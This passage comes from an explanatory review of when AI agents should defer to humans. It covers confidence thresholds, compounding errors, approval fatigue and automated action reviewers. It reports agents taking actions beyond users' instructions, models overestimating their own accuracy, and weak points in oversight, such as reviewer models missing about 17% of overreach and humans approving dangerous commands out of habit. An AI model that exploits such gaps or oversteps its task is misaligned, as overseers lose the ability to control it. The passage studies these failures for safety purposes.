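DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models make this choice, using recorded human decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model predicted the decision, then either acted on its prediction or passed the case to a person. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule for similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a certain credit score. By varying this figure, the researchers found the accuracy at which each model passed half its cases to a person.

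That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same company. Under the cost rule, 53% would be right if an error were about 2 times as bad as a question, and 91% if it were about 11 times as bad. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, so replacing the model alone can change how often an agent asks.

Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Some of the errors cancelled out in the averages. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80% and its true accuracy was 78%, but for particular types of case its estimates were up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

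The researchers then told the models that an error was four times as bad as asking. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 65% of cases at first, 76% when it was given this ratio, 73% when it reasoned for longer, and 87% with both. Training a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write out the calculation raised its score to 100%, even on a kind of decision that was not in its training. But the prompt still contained the accuracy figure, and without it the score fell to about 84% because the model made one up. The training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate *e*, which is harder.

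### Why step scores do not add up to a safe task

If an agent takes 20 steps and has a 98% chance of getting each one right, its chance of completing them all correctly depends on how its errors are distributed across runs. That chance is 67% (0.98²⁰) if the errors are independent, 98% if they are concentrated in as few runs as possible, and 60% if no run contains more than one.

The 5% rule would never trigger a question during such a task, because the chance of error at each step is only 2%. But if errors are independent, the whole task has a 33% chance of containing at least one. Asking a person about the whole plan could therefore be worthwhile even when asking about any single step is not, provided the person can spot the problem in the plan.

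An agent's errors depend on one another because each step builds on the ones before. Lin and colleagues measured this in 512 ALFWorld runs by Qwen3.5-9B, each limited to 50 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it took the agent further from its goal. If errors were independent, the success rates of the first 20 steps would multiply to give the share of runs with no errors by that point, which would be 49%. The actual share was 62%.

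The product of the model's stated confidences can also be too high. In a separate test with chains of four questions, it was far too high, mainly because the model was overconfident about each answer.

In the household tasks, Qwen made its first mistake about a third of the way through a run, and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, made its first about a fifth of the way through. At that step, Qwen's stated confidence in its action averaged 86% and Llama's averaged 84%. Judging by the study's other figures, this was about average for Llama and above average for Qwen, so low confidence did not mark the mistake. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake. But only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded, because undoing the damage used up too many steps.

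A trigger could instead use the model's forecast of whether it will complete the whole task. Lin and colleagues asked for this forecast at every step, and the forecasts became more overconfident as the runs went on. Over the last ten steps, they exceeded the true success rate by 42 points for Qwen and 83 for Llama. The number of steps predicted failure better, since failing runs tend to be long. It scored 76% for Qwen and 77% for Llama at telling successful runs from failed ones, where guessing scores 50%. The forecasts scored 53% for Qwen and 29% for Llama, which means Llama tended to be more confident in runs that failed.

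On questions that required several searches, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts ranked runs better than the step count did, although they were about 25 points too high even early on. Whether stated confidence is useful therefore has to be tested for each agent and task.

### Calling a larger model

Two systems from 2026 use token probabilities to decide when to get help from a larger model, rather than a person, during a task. In *ReDAct*, a small model proposes each action, and a large one takes over the step if the uncertainty score is above a threshold. As in ThriftyDAgger, the threshold is set to fit a budget, here an average of five calls to the large model per run.

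In ALFWorld, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded in 68% of runs by itself, and in 81% when perplexity triggered calls to GPT-5.2 at about 15% of steps. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 78%.

However, calling GPT-5.2 at random steps gave a success rate of 77%, so most of the improvement came from letting a better model take some of the steps, regardless of which ones. The uncertainty scores beat random calls in every combination of models Piatrashyn and colleagues tested, but here the advantage was only 4 points, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 points. The calls triggered by uncertainty also came mostly late in the runs, as the small model grew less certain the further it went wrong.

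Farzaneh and Simeone address a different weakness, which is that long reasoning can make a small model more confident in a bad action. Their system runs on a local device and can call a larger model in the cloud. It stops the reasoning when the probe indicates that the action has settled, and only then measures perplexity.

They choose the thresholds for both steps together. They run each candidate pair on a set of test tasks and keep the pairs that pass statistical tests for success and for the number of cloud calls. With at least 90% probability, the chosen pair keeps the average success rate above a set minimum and sends at most 70% of steps to the cloud on average. Like conformal prediction, this guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the test tasks.

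The guarantee can be weak. The guaranteed minimum success rate was 69% for short programs, 52% for a simulated household robot and only 22% for questions that required several searches. If no pair of thresholds passes the tests, the system never calls the cloud. That keeps cloud costs down, but a trigger for human takeover would need to always call a person in that case.

We can learn little from these results about calling a person, because a larger model can read the whole history in seconds and take over for five steps in every run without tiring. A person who had to do the same would soon be doing much of the agent's work.

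### How often agents ask, and how people answer

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action.

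*SWE-chat* (2026) reports a different pattern in coding sessions that developers agreed to share. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2% and corrected it after about 46% of their prompts. The users in the two studies may have worked differently, so neither study gives a general rate. The studies also don't establish whether the agent asked at the right moments.

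Permission requests differ from these questions because a fixed rule triggers them, however confident the model is. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. That rate could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

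The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. Still, the figures show how much fatigue could matter under the cost rule. If an error is 20 times as bad as asking a question and the person catches 17% of errors, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 29%. If the person catches 5%, asking is worthwhile only if the agent is certain to be wrong.

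People did better in a smaller randomised experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who reviewed each request approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Each saw seven such actions, which may have made them more cautious.

Evidence from real work also suggests that attention declines. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general drop in standards does not explain the change.

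Unclear approval requests add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that, in a model where reviewers tire, sending them more actions can make an agent less safe. The study did not test real people, but its result fits the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment.

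People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This is another reason to ask about a whole plan instead of each step.

### Rules about what an action can do

A rule based on an action's possible effects needs no estimate of uncertainty. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a rule for Codex, the company's coding agent. A sandbox limits where Codex can write files and whether it can use the network, and Codex must request approval to go beyond those limits.

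Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely, since users can review those edits later. Most other actions go through a check with more than 20 rules against things like permanently deleting data, sending it outside the company or turning off security logs.

Requiring a person's approval for every irreversible action might not take much of their time. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by agents built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 20 calls per task would need approval about once every six tasks. (Claude made these classifications from single calls, so it may have missed some harmful consequences.)

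Both companies now let a second model handle most approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for Codex. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with this reviewer, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it checks.

Anthropic's checking model is given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to approve something dangerous. In tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's instructions. With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

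When an action is blocked, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue, and the system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, these error rates imply that only about 17% of blocks are necessary, but most of the unnecessary ones just make the agent try again. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

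Rules don't catch a wrong figure in a report the agent is allowed to write, or a harmless-looking step that makes a later failure unavoidable, like removing the $2 item from the shopping cart. Rules that users write themselves can also be too loose. Among the first 94 participants in the randomised experiment, policies written in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than reviewing each action did.

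Uncertainty scores are most useful for catching mistakes that no rule forbids, especially when the agent may have misunderstood the request. They should be able to make the agent ask a person an extra question, but never let it skip an approval that a rule requires, because the agent may be confident for the wrong reasons.
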